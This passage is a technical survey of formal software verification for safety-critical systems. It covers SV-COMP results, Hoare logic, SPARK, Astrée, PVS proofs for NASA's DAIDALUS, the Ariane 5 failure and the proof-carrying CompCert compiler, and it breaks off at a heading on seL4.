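The annual Competition on Software Verification, SV-COMP, gives a broader picture of tools that work without human help. Beyer and Strejček report the 2026 results in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*. Each task consisted of a program and a property to prove or refute, and each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per task. The properties were general, such as never using memory incorrectly or always terminating. Tools earned 2 points for a correct proof and 1 point for correctly reporting a violation. They lost 16 points for a false alarm and 32 for a *wrong proof*, in which a tool declares a faulty program correct.

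| Category | Tool | Tasks solved | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All C programs | UAutomizer | 16,550 of 36,402 | 7 | 3 |
| All C programs | CPAchecker | 21,632 of 36,402 | 4 | 0 |
| Concurrent programs | Deagle | 2,513 of 3,124 | 1 | 3 |
| Real software systems | Mopsa | 1,920 of 4,394 | 0 | 0 |

UAutomizer won overall although CPAchecker solved more tasks, because proofs earn more points than violations and the competition balances scores across categories. The best tool for concurrent programs solved 80% of its tasks, far more than JPL's experience with automatic tools in the 2000s might suggest. However, the tasks are public and teams can fix problems their tools have with them before the final evaluation, so the tools may do less well on unfamiliar code. In the category drawn from real software, which includes Linux device drivers, the winner solved 44%.

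Wrong proofs were rare among the winners, but Deagle declared three faulty concurrent programs correct. The third-place tool, iekke, solved nearly as many tasks as Deagle but produced 22 wrong proofs. In many categories a tool must supply a *witness*, evidence for its answer that a separate program can check. Witnesses for proofs about concurrent programs were still on trial in 2026 and did not affect the scores. Beyer and Strejček could identify the wrong proofs because the organisers knew the expected answers, but an engineer verifying new flight software has no expected answers to check against.

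## Proving that code meets its contract

Havelund's group had to reduce an event counter to three values before SPIN could search the model. Deductive verification treats each variable as an unknown, as in algebra, so one proof can cover every value of a 32-bit counter.

### Working backwards from the result

Leroy's *How can we reason about software?* (2021) traces the idea to a 1949 paper by Turing. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* supplied the notation twenty years later. A *Hoare triple*, now usually written {P} C {Q}, means that if P is true before the code C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. P is the contract's precondition and Q is its postcondition.

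In 1975 Edsger Dijkstra turned such reasoning into a calculation. The *weakest precondition* of C for Q, written wp(C, Q), is the least demanding condition on the starting state that guarantees that C finishes with Q true. Three rules cover code without loops:

| Code | Weakest precondition for Q |
|---|---|
| x := e | Q with e written in place of x |
| C1; C2 | wp(C1, wp(C2, Q)) |
| if B then C1 else C2 | (B → wp(C1, Q)) and (not B → wp(C2, Q)) |

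The rule for an assignment `x := e` works backwards because x ends up with the value that e had beforehand. If m > 5 must be true after `m := n + 1`, then n + 1 > 5 must be true before it.

The water tank's two lines need all three rules. The level must end the cycle between 0 and 10, and the calculation starts from there:

```
after both lines:                0 <= level <= 10
before level = level - 1:        1 <= level <= 11
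before the if, when level <= 1:  1 <= level + 9 <= 11
before the if, when level > 1:   1 <= level <= 11
```

The third line is true for levels down to −8 and the fourth for levels up to 11, so the weakest precondition is −8 ≤ level ≤ 11. Under the contract, the starting level is between 0 and 10, which satisfies the weakest precondition and completes the proof. To also cover the level just after refilling, an engineer would add an assertion between the two lines.

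### Averaging two sensor readings

Suppose a program averages two readings, a and b, in signed 16-bit arithmetic, where the largest value is 32,767. With the obvious formula, `(a + b) / 2`, two readings of 20,000 give a sum of 40,000, which does not fit. Hoare listed three ways a computer might treat such an overflow. It might stop the program, which leaves no average; use the largest value it can represent, which gives an average of 16,383; or wrap around to the other end of the range, which gives −12,768.

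The Hoare triple covers only runs that finish, so it is still true if the computer stops the program. Verification tools therefore add a separate condition for every operation that could fail.

SPARK is a subset of the language Ada in which programmers write contracts as part of the code. A contract for the average could be:

```
function Average (A, B : Integer_16) return Integer_16 with
  Pre  => 0 <= A and A <= B,
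  Post => A <= Average'Result and Average'Result <= B;
```

SPARK's proof tool, GNATprove, turns the code and contract into formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas mixing logic and arithmetic can be satisfied. The formulas describe a failure, so the hoped-for answer is that no values satisfy them. In outline, the overflow query for `(a + b) / 2` is:

```
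(declare-const a Int)
(declare-const b Int)
(assert (and (<= 0 a) (<= a b) (<= b 32767)))
(assert (> (+ a b) 32767))
(check-sat)
```

The solver returns `sat`, meaning that a failure is possible, and can give 20,000 and 20,000 as an example. For `a + (b - a) / 2`, the corresponding queries return `unsat`. This can be checked by hand. Since 0 ≤ a ≤ b, the difference b − a lies between 0 and 32,767. Half of it is no larger than b − a, so adding that half to a gives at most b. No step overflows, and the result lies between a and b.

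The postcondition is weaker than it looks, because a function that always returned A would satisfy it. A stronger postcondition would require (B − m) − (m − A) to be 0 or 1, where m is the result. This makes m the midpoint of A and B, rounded down, and the second formula satisfies this requirement too.

The precondition requires every caller to prove that its two readings are in order and not negative. Without it, readings of −20,000 and 20,000 would make the difference b − a 40,000, which overflows. A thermometer that can read below zero therefore needs a different formula.

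Many C compilers widen 16-bit numbers to 32 bits before adding them, which makes `(a + b) / 2` safe. Hoare expected proofs to expose this kind of dependence on the machine. A proof that used only machine-independent rules would fail, and the programmer could then change the code or state the dependence as a precondition.

### Loops

Hoare's own example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, using whole numbers that are never negative:

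```
r := x; q := 0
while y <= r:
    r := r - y
    q := q + 1
```

The three rules would need a separate case for no passes through the loop, one pass, two passes and so on. GNATprove expands simple loops this way if they have fewer than 20 passes. For other loops, the proof needs an invariant and works by induction. If the invariant is true before the loop and each pass keeps it true, it is true after any number of passes. When the loop ends, the invariant is true and the loop's condition is false.

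Here the invariant is x = r + y × q. It is true at the start, when r is x and q is 0. Each pass subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q, which leaves r + y × q unchanged. At the end r is less than y, so q is the quotient and r is the remainder.

All of this can also be proved when y is 0, even though the loop then never ends. To prove that a loop ends, engineers supply a *variant*, a whole number that never drops below zero and gets smaller on each pass. The remainder r can serve as the variant if y is at least 1. If y could be 0, the proof that r gets smaller fails, and the engineer can see that the precondition y ≥ 1 is needed.

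The next program finds the largest of the n elements of an array A, numbered from 0, where n is at least 1:

```
m := A[0]; i := 1
while i < n:
    if A[i] > m: m := A[i]
    i := i + 1
```

The postcondition has two parts. No element is larger than m, and some element equals m. Without the second part, a program that always returned 32,767 would be correct for 16-bit data. The invariant, I(i, m), states the same facts about the elements examined so far:

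```
1 <= i <= n
and for all k:   0 <= k < i implies A[k] <= m
and for some k:  0 <= k < i and A[k] = m
```

With n − i as the variant, the tool has to prove these formulas:

```
start:       n >= 1 implies I(1, A[0])
index:       I(i, m) and i < n implies 0 <= i < n
larger:      I(i, m) and i < n and A[i] > m implies I(i+1, A[i])
not larger:  I(i, m) and i < n and A[i] <= m implies I(i+1, m)
variant:     I(i, m) and i < n implies 0 <= n-(i+1) < n-i
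end:         I(i, m) and i >= n implies
                 (for all k:  0 <= k < n implies A[k] <= m)
                 and (for some k:  0 <= k < n and A[k] = m)
```

A real tool would also check that `i + 1` does not overflow. In the "larger" case, every earlier element is at most m, and m is less than A[i], so A[i] is the largest so far. In the "end" case, i ≥ n and i ≤ n, so i equals n and the invariant covers the whole array. The solver receives the negation of each formula. If none of the negations can be satisfied, the program is correct for arrays of every length that the integer type can index.

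### When a proof fails

If the programmer forgets the last line of the invariant, the "end" formula fails, and the solver might return the array [3, 5] with i = 2 and m = 9 as a counterexample. Those values satisfy the rest of the invariant, but no element equals 9. The program actually returns 5 for [3, 5] and never sets m to 9. The code is correct, but the weakened invariant allows a state that the code cannot reach.

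If the programmer had instead typed `<` for `>` in the comparison, the "not larger" formula would fail. Running the program would show the mistake, because it would return 3 for [3, 5]. *How to Investigate Unproved Checks*, from GNATprove's developer, AdaCore, recommends running the program first, since SPARK's contracts can be checked during execution. If a check fails during the run, the code or the contract is wrong, but either could still be wrong if every check passes.

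AdaCore's *How to Write Loop Invariants* works through a binary search, which looks for a value in a sorted array by repeatedly halving the part still to be searched. The code is correct and computes its midpoint with the safe formula above. Without an invariant, however, GNATprove reports two problems. One message, slightly shortened, reads:

```
medium: array index check might fail
   28 |  if A (Med) < I then
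   + possible fix: loop at line 23 should mention Med
     in a loop invariant
   + provers reached step limit before completing the proof
```

The other message concerns the postcondition, because GNATprove could not prove that the value is absent from the array when the search returns "not found". In both cases the prover lacks facts about earlier passes through the loop. Adding an invariant that both ends of the search range stay inside the array removes the first message. To remove the second, the programmer must add an invariant that if the value is in the array, it lies between those two ends.

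Both messages mention a step limit, although the real cause was a missing invariant. A solver can use up all its steps on a formula that does not follow from the facts it was given, so a step-limit message does not by itself mean that more time would help. AdaCore advises raising the tool's effort level until it proves nothing more, and adding assertions at intermediate points. If the prover succeeds with those assertions in place, it only needed the proof broken into smaller parts. If one assertion on one path still fails, information is probably missing there. *How the Analyzer can Help the User Help the Analyzer* (2021) describes how GNATprove splits a failed property and displays the smallest part it could not prove.

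Solvers fail to prove some true formulas, especially those that multiply or divide variables or use floating-point numbers. An engineer can then supply a lemma, finish the proof by hand in another tool, or tell GNATprove to accept the claim without proof. Accepting a claim this way enlarges the trusted base, and a false assumption can make later false statements provable. According to AdaCore's *How to View GNATprove Output*, the summary table counts checks justified by a user in their own column, separate from proved checks. A reviewer should read that column before accepting a result that shows no unproved checks.

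### Annotated code and proof assistants

Frama-C does for C much of what SPARK does for Ada. Programmers write contracts in special comments, and a component called WP calculates weakest preconditions. Both toolsets verify one function at a time. When a function calls another, the prover uses only the called function's contract, not its code. Moy (2017), in *Formal program verification in avionics certification*, says this makes it possible to prove strong properties of large programs, but programmers must write all the contracts. Moy managed SPARK at AdaCore, so he had an interest in its success. He reports that Lockheed Martin first used SPARK in 1997, for the control software of the C-130J transport aircraft, and that Airbus used Frama-C's predecessor on the A380 in place of unit tests.

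In a proof assistant, the user states definitions and theorems and guides the proof, while the machine checks every step. This takes more work than using an automatic solver, but it suits theorems that solvers rarely prove alone, such as statements about curved flight paths at every moment of a turn. NASA usually uses PVS, from the research institute SRI International. By 2021 NASA had a library of about 30,000 lemmas proved in PVS, which new proofs can reuse.

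GNATprove and Frama-C analyse the source code itself. A PVS theorem is usually about a mathematical description of an algorithm, so engineers need further evidence that the code matches that description.

### Keeping aircraft apart

The remote pilot of an unmanned aircraft can't watch for other traffic from a cockpit. NASA's DAIDALUS (Detect and Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems) predicts whether the aircraft will come too close to another and shows which directions to avoid. NASA describes it as a reference implementation of DO-365, an industry standard for such equipment.

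Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues, in *DAIDALUS*, define "too close" by a formula. Two aircraft stop being *well clear* when they break a vertical and a horizontal limit at the same time. By default, they break the vertical limit when their altitudes differ by 450 feet or less. They break the horizontal limit when they are within D = 4,000 feet of each other, or when they are on course to pass within that distance and a time estimate τ is between 0 and 35 seconds. For aircraft getting closer,

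τ = (D² − s²) / (s · v)

where s is their relative horizontal position and v their relative velocity. Two aircraft at the same altitude, approaching head-on at a combined 500 feet per second, stop being well clear when they are about 18,400 feet apart.

To find the bands of directions that it marks as conflicts, DAIDALUS divides a possible turn into steps, by default of 1 degree. One PVS theorem establishes that the algorithm marks a step as a conflict exactly when turning that far would lead to a loss of well-clear status within the prediction period, which rules out both missed conflicts and false ones. The theorem applies to a model in which the pilot's aircraft turns at a constant rate and then flies straight, the others keep their present velocity, and all positions are correct.

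NASA reports that properties proved in PVS also helped to eliminate two of three proposed definitions of well clear. One of these properties was that two aircraft flying straight can lose well-clear status during at most one interval. Without this property, a warning could end and begin again even though neither aircraft had manoeuvred.

The code that runs is in Java and C++. Muñoz and colleagues kept it close to the PVS definitions, then ran the code and the definitions on 95 difficult encounters averaging 180 time steps each. Because rounding can shift the edge of a band slightly, they sampled 400 random points in each band and counted two bands as different if more than 1% of the points disagreed. Fewer than 0.1% of the time steps showed a difference. These tests are good evidence that the code matches the definitions, but they don't prove it.

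The theorems also assume exact real numbers, while the code rounds. For example, the formula for τ applies only if s · v is negative, which means the aircraft are getting closer. If the true value is just below zero, the program can round it to zero and take the wrong branch. Bernardes Ferreira, Moscato and colleagues addressed this for one module of DAIDALUS in *A provably correct floating-point implementation of Well Clear Avionics Concepts*. Their tool PRECiSA generated C code from the PVS definitions, together with a bound ε on the rounding error. The code takes a branch only if s · v is below −ε or at least ε, and otherwise returns a warning. In an example with all inputs between 1 and 2, ε was 3.55 × 10⁻¹⁵.

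Frama-C then turned the contracts of the generated code into formulas, which the researchers proved in PVS. The proofs establish that if the inputs stay within stated ranges, any answer the C code gives without a warning agrees with the real-number definition. The module covers the definition of well clear and the prediction of a violation, but not the bands of directions. Designers would also have to decide what an aircraft does when the code returns a warning.

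### The MSX tracking software

*Using SDVS to Assess the Correctness of Ada Software* (Menas, Bouler and colleagues, 1994) describes an early proof about Ada code written for a real spacecraft, the Midcourse Space Experiment (MSX). In 1993 a team at the Aerospace Corporation chose about 900 lines of MSX's tracking software. This code assembled incoming commands into messages that changed tracking parameters, and stored the messages in memory.

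The team's prover, SDVS, could not handle several features of the code, so the team changed the code first. They turned three concurrent tasks and a procedure triggered by interrupts into ordinary procedures, which a new main program called in a fixed order. They replaced assembly-language routines with Ada code. They also made the function that checked each command for transmission errors always report success, assuming that every command arrived intact.

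SDVS ran the program on symbols instead of numbers. The main loop never ends, so the team needed an invariant, and constructing it took most of the work of developing the proof. There were 61 types of message, each with its own path through the code, and the team proved that the program processed 57 of them correctly. The other four, the longest, needed more than the 300 megabytes of memory available. A complete run would have taken about a week, longer than the computer usually ran without interruption, so the team divided it into smaller runs.

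Menas and colleagues state that they did not verify the original code. They modified it so that any failure in the new version would also be a failure in the original, but the original could still have failures that the new version did not. In their version the message queue never held more than one message, whereas the real queue could hold 30 and might lose the 31st. The changes had also removed the concurrency, where the Remote Agent's worst errors occurred, and the team suspected that any remaining errors were in the parts it had not verified.

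The team found two errors, both by reading the code and corresponding with its developers. Late in the year, it tried proving a separate statement about each major procedure and using that statement wherever the program called the procedure. This was easier than expected and greatly reduced the computing time. SPARK and Frama-C now use contracts in the same way.

### Skill, effort and upkeep

The best figures on effort in these sources are for microprocessor verification. Miller reports that proving the microcode of one Rockwell Collins processor in PVS took 308 hours per instruction, counting the whole project. About two-thirds of the hours went into writing and reviewing the specifications, and under a quarter into the proofs. A second processor took about 38 hours per instruction. The team reused its libraries and proof methods, and the designers had learned to write the specifications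 themselves. But the second processor was also much simpler and had been designed to be verifiable, so experience explains only part of the reduction.

Miller concluded that developers learn verification tools more easily than verification experts learn a complicated product. SPARK mainly requires developers to learn to write contracts and invariants and to diagnose failed proofs, while PVS requires them to learn more. Bernardes Ferreira and colleagues generated their code and error bounds automatically, but still needed expertise to simplify the original definitions, prove the simplified version equivalent and complete the final proofs.

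Proofs also need maintenance. If a programmer rewrites a function's body but keeps its contract, the tool must prove that function again, but its callers' proofs remain valid. If the contract changes, the callers' proofs may fail too. Miller recommends making proofs easy to repeat after every change, as developers do with tests, and stating properties in terms that don't depend on a design's internal structure.

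Changes to the proof tools can cause similar work. When Bernardes Ferreira and colleagues adopted a new PVS description of floating-point numbers, checking its definitions became six times faster. But many of their older proof strategies stopped working, and they had to repair the proofs. Researchers have begun to use AI for such repairs in SPARK.

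## Ruling out runtime errors in a whole program

The MSX team had to construct a loop invariant for its 900 lines of code. Abstract interpretation finds invariants automatically in programs hundreds of times longer, without contracts, but it usually proves much less. It normally targets *runtime errors*, which are operations with no valid result, such as an overflow, a division by zero or an access outside an array. The programming language largely determines what counts as a runtime error, so nobody has to write a specification.

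A program free of runtime errors can still do the wrong thing. The Mars Polar Lander's engines probably stopped because a flag stayed set. That is a valid value for a flag, so an analyser that looks only for runtime errors would not have reported the fault.

### Calculating with ranges

Patrick and Radhia Cousot published the theory of abstract interpretation in 1977. An analyser can run a program on sets of values, the simplest of which are intervals, like the ranges in the water-tank example. If x lies in [a, b] and y in [c, d], then x + y lies in [a + c, b + d] and x − y in [a − d, b − c]. Where two branches of the program meet, the analyser takes the smallest interval that covers both. Researchers also use intervals to bound the outputs of neural networks.

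Loops are the difficult part. This one counts to 100:

```
i = 0
while i < 100:
    i = i + 1
```

The analyser looks for an interval that contains i every time execution reaches the test. It starts with [0, 0]. One pass through the loop adds the value 1, which gives [0, 1], and another gives [0, 2]. Continuing like this would take 100 rounds here, and a control program's main loop is meant to run for ever. So after a few rounds the analyser applies *widening*: it sees that the upper limit keeps growing and replaces it with infinity. It then checks the result and improves it:

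```
after widening:                 [0, infinity)
values that pass i < 100:       [0, 99]
after i = i + 1:                [1, 100]
combined with the start, 0:     [0, 100]
```

The third line lies inside the first, so [0, infinity) is an invariant, though not a useful one. The last line gives a better invariant, [0, 100], because any value in that range that passes the test is still in the range after gaining 1. This recovery step is called *narrowing*. Inside the loop, i is at most 99, so it can safely index an array of 100 elements numbered from 0. When the loop ends, i is in [0, 100] and at least 100, so it is 100.

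If the programmer had written `i != 100`, the program would behave identically, but the recovery would fail. Removing 100 from [0, infinity) does not leave an interval, so the analyser would keep the infinite limit and warn that `i` might overflow.

### A false alarm and how to remove it

Intervals also lose information when variables depend on each other. Suppose x is a whole number in [0, 10] and the program sets y = x. The difference x − y is always 0, but the analyser stores only the range [0, 10] for each variable, so it calculates [0 − 10, 10 − 0], or [−10, 10]. If the program then divides by x − y + 1, which is always 1, the analyser warns of a division by zero because its range for the divisor, [−9, 11], includes 0.

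A *relational domain* stores facts about several variables together. Octagons, for example, store limits on the sum and difference of two variables. After y = x, an octagon records that x − y ≤ 0 and y − x ≤ 0, so the difference is 0 and the alarm disappears. The computing time for octagons grows with the cube of the number of variables. Polyhedra can express more relations, but the computation they require grows exponentially.

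Simple algebra sometimes achieves the same result with less computation. Cousot, Cousot and colleagues (2005) mention in *The ASTRÉE Analyzer* that automatically generated code contains sequences like `Z=X; Y=X-Z`. Their analyser records that Z equals X and simplifies the second statement to `Y=0`.

### Fitting Astrée to flight-control code

Researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began writing Astrée, an analyser for C programs, in November 2001. Airbus had already evaluated existing tools. Mauborgne, one of Astrée's developers, says in the slides *ASTRÉE* that the company could not investigate large numbers of false alarms, and expected little from bug finders because its critical software contained very few bugs.

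The developers narrowed the problem to one family of programs, which read their inputs, calculate, write their outputs, wait for a clock tick and repeat. These programs do not use recursion or allocate memory while running. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2007; first presented in 2003) describes how the developers adapted the tool. They chose a program that had run for ten years without a runtime error, so that in principle every alarm was false. They traced a sample of alarms to their causes, improved the analyser and ran it again. One improvement typically removed dozens or even hundreds of alarms.

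One general change was to have Astrée group variables that appeared together in the same block of code, because the program had about 10,000 global variables, far too many for one octagon. For one version, this produced 2,600 octagons of about four variables each. Only 400 of them improved the result, so later runs could omit the rest.

Another change was to widen in steps. An example on the developers' website, École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, repeats the assignment `X = 0.9 * X + 35`, starting from X = 5. The value rises towards 350, but no test in the loop limits it, so if the analyzer widened straight to infinity, narrowing could not recover a finite bound. Astrée tries a list of thresholds first. If these were powers of ten, 100 would fail as an upper bound because 0.9 × 100 + 35 is 125, but 1,000 would hold because 0.9 × 1,000 + 35 is 935. The resulting range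 is loose but rules out an overflow.

Other changes depended on knowledge of control engineering. Flight-control programs use digital filters to smooth sensor readings, and a common kind calculates each output from the two before it:

new = a × last − b × previous + t

Here t is the input's contribution. In the developers' example, a is 1.5 and b is 0.7. If both earlier outputs lie between −M and M, interval arithmetic allows the new output to reach 2.2M plus the input's contribution. The range more than doubles on each pass, so no threshold can bound it.

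The real outputs do stay within limits. To show this, Blanchet and colleagues considered the quantity

E = last² − a × last × previous + b × previous²

When the input contributes nothing, each step of the filter multiplies E by exactly b, and so multiplies √E by √b. An input contribution of size at most T adds at most T to √E. So if √E starts no larger than T / (1 − √b), it never exceeds that limit. With b = 0.7 and T = 1, the limit is about 6.12, which keeps every output between about −13.8 and 13.8, ignoring rounding errors.

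The condition on E describes an ellipse if a² < 4b. Each step of the filter rotates and shrinks the set of possible output pairs. Cousot and colleagues explain that a rotated box always has a corner outside the original box, but the filter maps the ellipse into itself. They doubted that a tool could derive the ellipse from its own failed proofs. A person had to notice the pattern before Astrée could apply it to every such filter.

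Astrée had to handle rounding separately. One of the École Normale Supérieure's examples adds 1 to a number near 2⁵⁰, subtracts 1 from the same number, and stores both results in 32-bit variables. Their difference should be 2, but the program prints 134,217,728, the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers of that size. Astrée treats each floating-point operation as the exact result plus an error of limited size, and rounds its own calculations outwards so they remain sound.

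Small errors can also build up over a long run. In another example, with inputs between −20 and 20, Astrée accounts for errors accumulated over 3.6 million clock ticks and finds that one variable stays within about ±30.72. This bound depends on the user's statement that the system never runs longer. Ruling out overflow in counters of outside events relies on the same kind of statement, since a counter that rises at most once per tick cannot overflow if the number of ticks is small enough.

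### Results at Airbus

The analyser that the team started with gave 1,200 false alarms on the program of 132,000 lines. The published results after that are now more than twenty years old:

| Reported for | Lines of C | Alarms left | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest program in the 2003 paper | 132,000 | 11, or 3 in some versions | 1 h 40 min |
| Airbus A340 primary flight control, November 2003 | 132,000 | 0 | 1 h 20 min |
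| Control programs in the 2005 paper | 70,000 | 0 | 46 min |
| | 226,000 | 0 | 3 h 57 min |
| | 400,000 | 0 | 11 h 48 min |

Reusing the list of helpful octagons cut the first of these times to 40 minutes. Airbus applied Astrée to the A380's flight-control software at the end of 2004, a few months before the aircraft first flew. Cousot (2007) reported that this software was a million lines long.

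Going from 11 alarms to none matters because engineers can rely on the result as a whole only after showing that every remaining alarm is false. After an operation that might fail, Astrée continues with only those values for which the operation succeeds. If a divisor might be 0, for example, the rest of the analysis assumes that it is not. So if even one alarm is real, the absence of alarms in later code proves nothing about the runs in which that error occurs.

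All these figures come from Astrée's developers, who had tuned the tool to this family of programs. They are strong evidence that a sound analysis of a large flight-control program is possible, but only weak evidence of how many alarms a different kind of program would produce. The developers later extended Astrée to some other aerospace software, including a safety unit in the docking software of the ATV, a European cargo spacecraft (Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues, *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation*). AbsInt has sold Astrée commercially since December 2009.

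In 2018, Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues at Airbus reported in *Formalise to automate* that the company used Astrée before certification to prove the absence of runtime errors in safety-critical control programs. They also considered it mature enough for large avionics programs with concurrent tasks, which the original version could not handle. Astrée also supported deductive proofs of the same code by checking that no arithmetic overflows, an assumption that makes functions easier to prove in Frama-C. Airbus's own tools extract the ranges of the program's inputs from the formal design and supply them to Astrée.

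### The first flight of Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 was lost because nobody had checked the range of a value in its software. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, both units that measured its attitude and movement shut down about 37 seconds after the main engine's ignition sequence began. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the cause to one line of Ada code.

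The line converted a 64-bit floating-point number to a signed 16-bit integer, which can hold at most 32,767. The number, called BH for "horizontal bias", depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity and had grown too large. The conversion raised an exception, and the specification required the unit to stop its processor after any exception.

That rule made sense for random hardware faults, when a backup can take over. But the two units ran identical software on the same flight, so the backup had failed in the same way about 0.05 seconds before the active unit did. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and aerodynamic forces broke the rocket apart.

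The failed calculation was meant to align the sensors before launch and had no use in flight. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the crew could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence, but its designers kept the function so that both rockets would use the same software.

The engineers had known that the conversion could fail. They wanted the processor to use no more than 80% of its capacity, so they did not protect every conversion. They examined each operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, including BH, because they believed those three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this. On Ariane 5, horizontal velocity built up five times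 faster than on Ariane 4.

An interval analyser would have needed the same missing fact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that BH grows in proportion to horizontal velocity and stays within ±10,000 on Ariane 4 but within ±50,000 on Ariane 5. A sound analyser would correctly report that the conversion cannot overflow if given the Ariane 4 range, but would raise an alarm at the same line if given the Ariane 5 range. The project's partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so an analyst who took input ranges from that document would not have found the Ariane 5 range.

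When the surroundings are uncertain, Bertrane and colleagues suggest a more cautious approach: letting an input take any value its hardware register can hold, since well-designed software should cope with a faulty sensor anyway. This would probably have produced an alarm about BH on either rocket. But the engineers had already identified the same risk by hand and dismissed it with an argument that was wrong for Ariane 5, so they might have dismissed the tool's alarm too.

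A tool would more likely have helped by making the developers write their argument down as a numerical range. The board found that the volume of documentation had in effect hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. It recommended that the project identify every implicit assumption about the values that equipment supplies, verify the range of every variable, and include trajectory data in specifications and tests. In *Ariane 501* (1996), ESA announced that the alignment function would stop after lift-off and that tests would feed simulations of real trajectories to the units' electronics.

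Some advocates of contracts argued that a written precondition on the conversion would have saved the rocket, because any competent quality team would have checked every call against it. *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* replies that this requires a series of events, beginning with somebody documenting the right condition in the original code, and that circumstances specific to the Ariane project could have prevented any of them. The same objection applies to the input ranges of an analyser. Airbus generates these ranges from the design, which helps to keep them current, but this practice could not have supplied a trajectory that the partners had deliberately left out.

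### Sound analysers and bug finders

Some bug finders give up soundness by looking for only certain kinds of error, and others by showing only the warnings most likely to be real. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards* quotes DO-333, the aviation standard's supplement on formal methods, under which an analysis counts as formal only if it is sound.

Sound analysis can leave engineers with many false alarms to rule out. According to the École Normale Supérieure, general-purpose analysers typically raise false alarms on 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations. Even a rate of 1% would leave 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations. Blanchet and colleagues estimated that at a rate of 5%, proving by hand that every alarm was false would take several person-years for a program of a few hundred thousand lines.

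A bug finder is usually the better choice for code that changes every day and still contains many ordinary mistakes, because developers can fix the errors it reports without first checking thousands of doubtful cases. Much everyday software also uses features that the 2005 version of Astrée excluded, such as dynamic memory allocation and C libraries.

Sound analysis becomes more worthwhile when few errors remain and any one of them could destroy an aircraft. Cousot (2008) argues for formally verifying that such software is free of at least some common kinds of bug, which an unsound tool cannot do. He had an interest in that conclusion as a creator of Astrée, but it follows from the fact that unsound tools can miss bugs of the kinds they look for. Flight-control code is also among the easiest to analyse soundly, because its programmers already avoid the features that are hardest to analyse,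 and a manufacturer can spread the work of tuning an analyser over several generations of similar programs.

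## Carrying the proof down to the compiler, operating system and hardware

Astrée, GNATprove and Frama-C analyse source code, which no processor runs directly. A compiler translates it into machine instructions, an operating system schedules those instructions and controls which memory they can access, and the hardware executes them. A fault in any of these layers can cause a failure that the source-code proof had ruled out. For each layer, engineers can either prove that it works or add it to the trusted base.

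### A compiler with its own proof

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes a 2009 version that produced code for the PowerPC processors common in avionics. The main theorem is that if the compiler accepts a program, and the program does nothing undefined when it runs, then the compiled code performs the same inputs and outputs in the same order as the source program, and ends or runs forever just as the source program would.

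CompCert's theorem does not cover programs with errors such as reading outside an array, so before relying on it, an engineer needs a proof like Astrée's that the program has no such errors. The theorem also allows the compiler to refuse programs. Even a compiler that refused every program would satisfy it, so only testing can show that CompCert is useful.

The proof works by *simulation*. Leroy defines when a state of the source program matches a state of the compiled one. He then proves that the starting states match and that, whenever the source program takes a step, the compiled program can take steps with the same visible effect and reach a matching state. By induction, the two programs stay matched for the whole run.

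The hard part is choosing the definition of a match. Suppose a compiler keeps both x and y in register r1, which starts with the value of a:

```
source             compiled
x := a + 1         r1 := r1 + 1
y := x * 2         r1 := r1 * 2
return y           return r1
```

If a is 3, then after the second line x is 4, y is 8 and r1 holds 8. Register r1 no longer equals x, but the compiled code is still correct because the program never uses x again. Leroy therefore requires a variable to equal its register only if the program may still use the variable's current value.

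CompCert translates a program in 14 passes, each with its own proof, and the proofs combine into one for the whole chain. For one difficult task, assigning variables to registers, Leroy used unproved code to compute the assignment and a small proved checker to confirm that no two variables conflict. If the check fails, compilation stops.

The project took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq, 76% of them correctness proofs. On a small set of test programs, the compiled code ran 12% slower than code from the widely used compiler GCC at its second optimisation level, and more than twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code. The comparison with unoptimised code matters because makers of critical software often turned optimisation off so that people could review the machine code.

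Leroy also lists what users still had to trust, including the formal definitions of C and of the PowerPC instructions, the unproved parser, assembler and linker, the tools used to build CompCert, and Coq. He thought Coq was the least worrying of these and the definitions were perhaps the most delicate.

### Random programs as a test of compilers

An independent group soon tested CompCert and ordinary compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*). The group compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared checksums of the program's variables. A compiler whose checksum differed from the majority was probably wrong.

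Voting only works if each program has a single correct answer. The C standard of the time listed 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 cases in which a compiler may choose between options, and Csmith had to avoid them all or make sure they did not affect the result. Voting also fails if compilers make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer.

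In three years they reported 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another open-source compiler. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority. Every compiler in the study crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Four of the GCC bugs and 19 of the LLVM bugs appeared even with optimisation turned off.

Six bugs in CompCert silently produced wrong code. All six were in the unproved front end, which made mistakes such as treating a signed comparison as unsigned. Two other bugs produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, which does not fit in that instruction's 16-bit field. The proof did not rule this out because the formal definition of PowerPC did not limit the size of the number. The assembler rejected the instruction, so no wrong program resulted.

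Leroy's team responded by extending the proof to part of the front end. Yang and colleagues then tested the development version for about six years of processor time and found no more wrong code. They also found none of the optimiser bugs they had found in every other compiler. This is strong evidence for the proof, although Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory allocation.

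### seL4, a kernel with a proof

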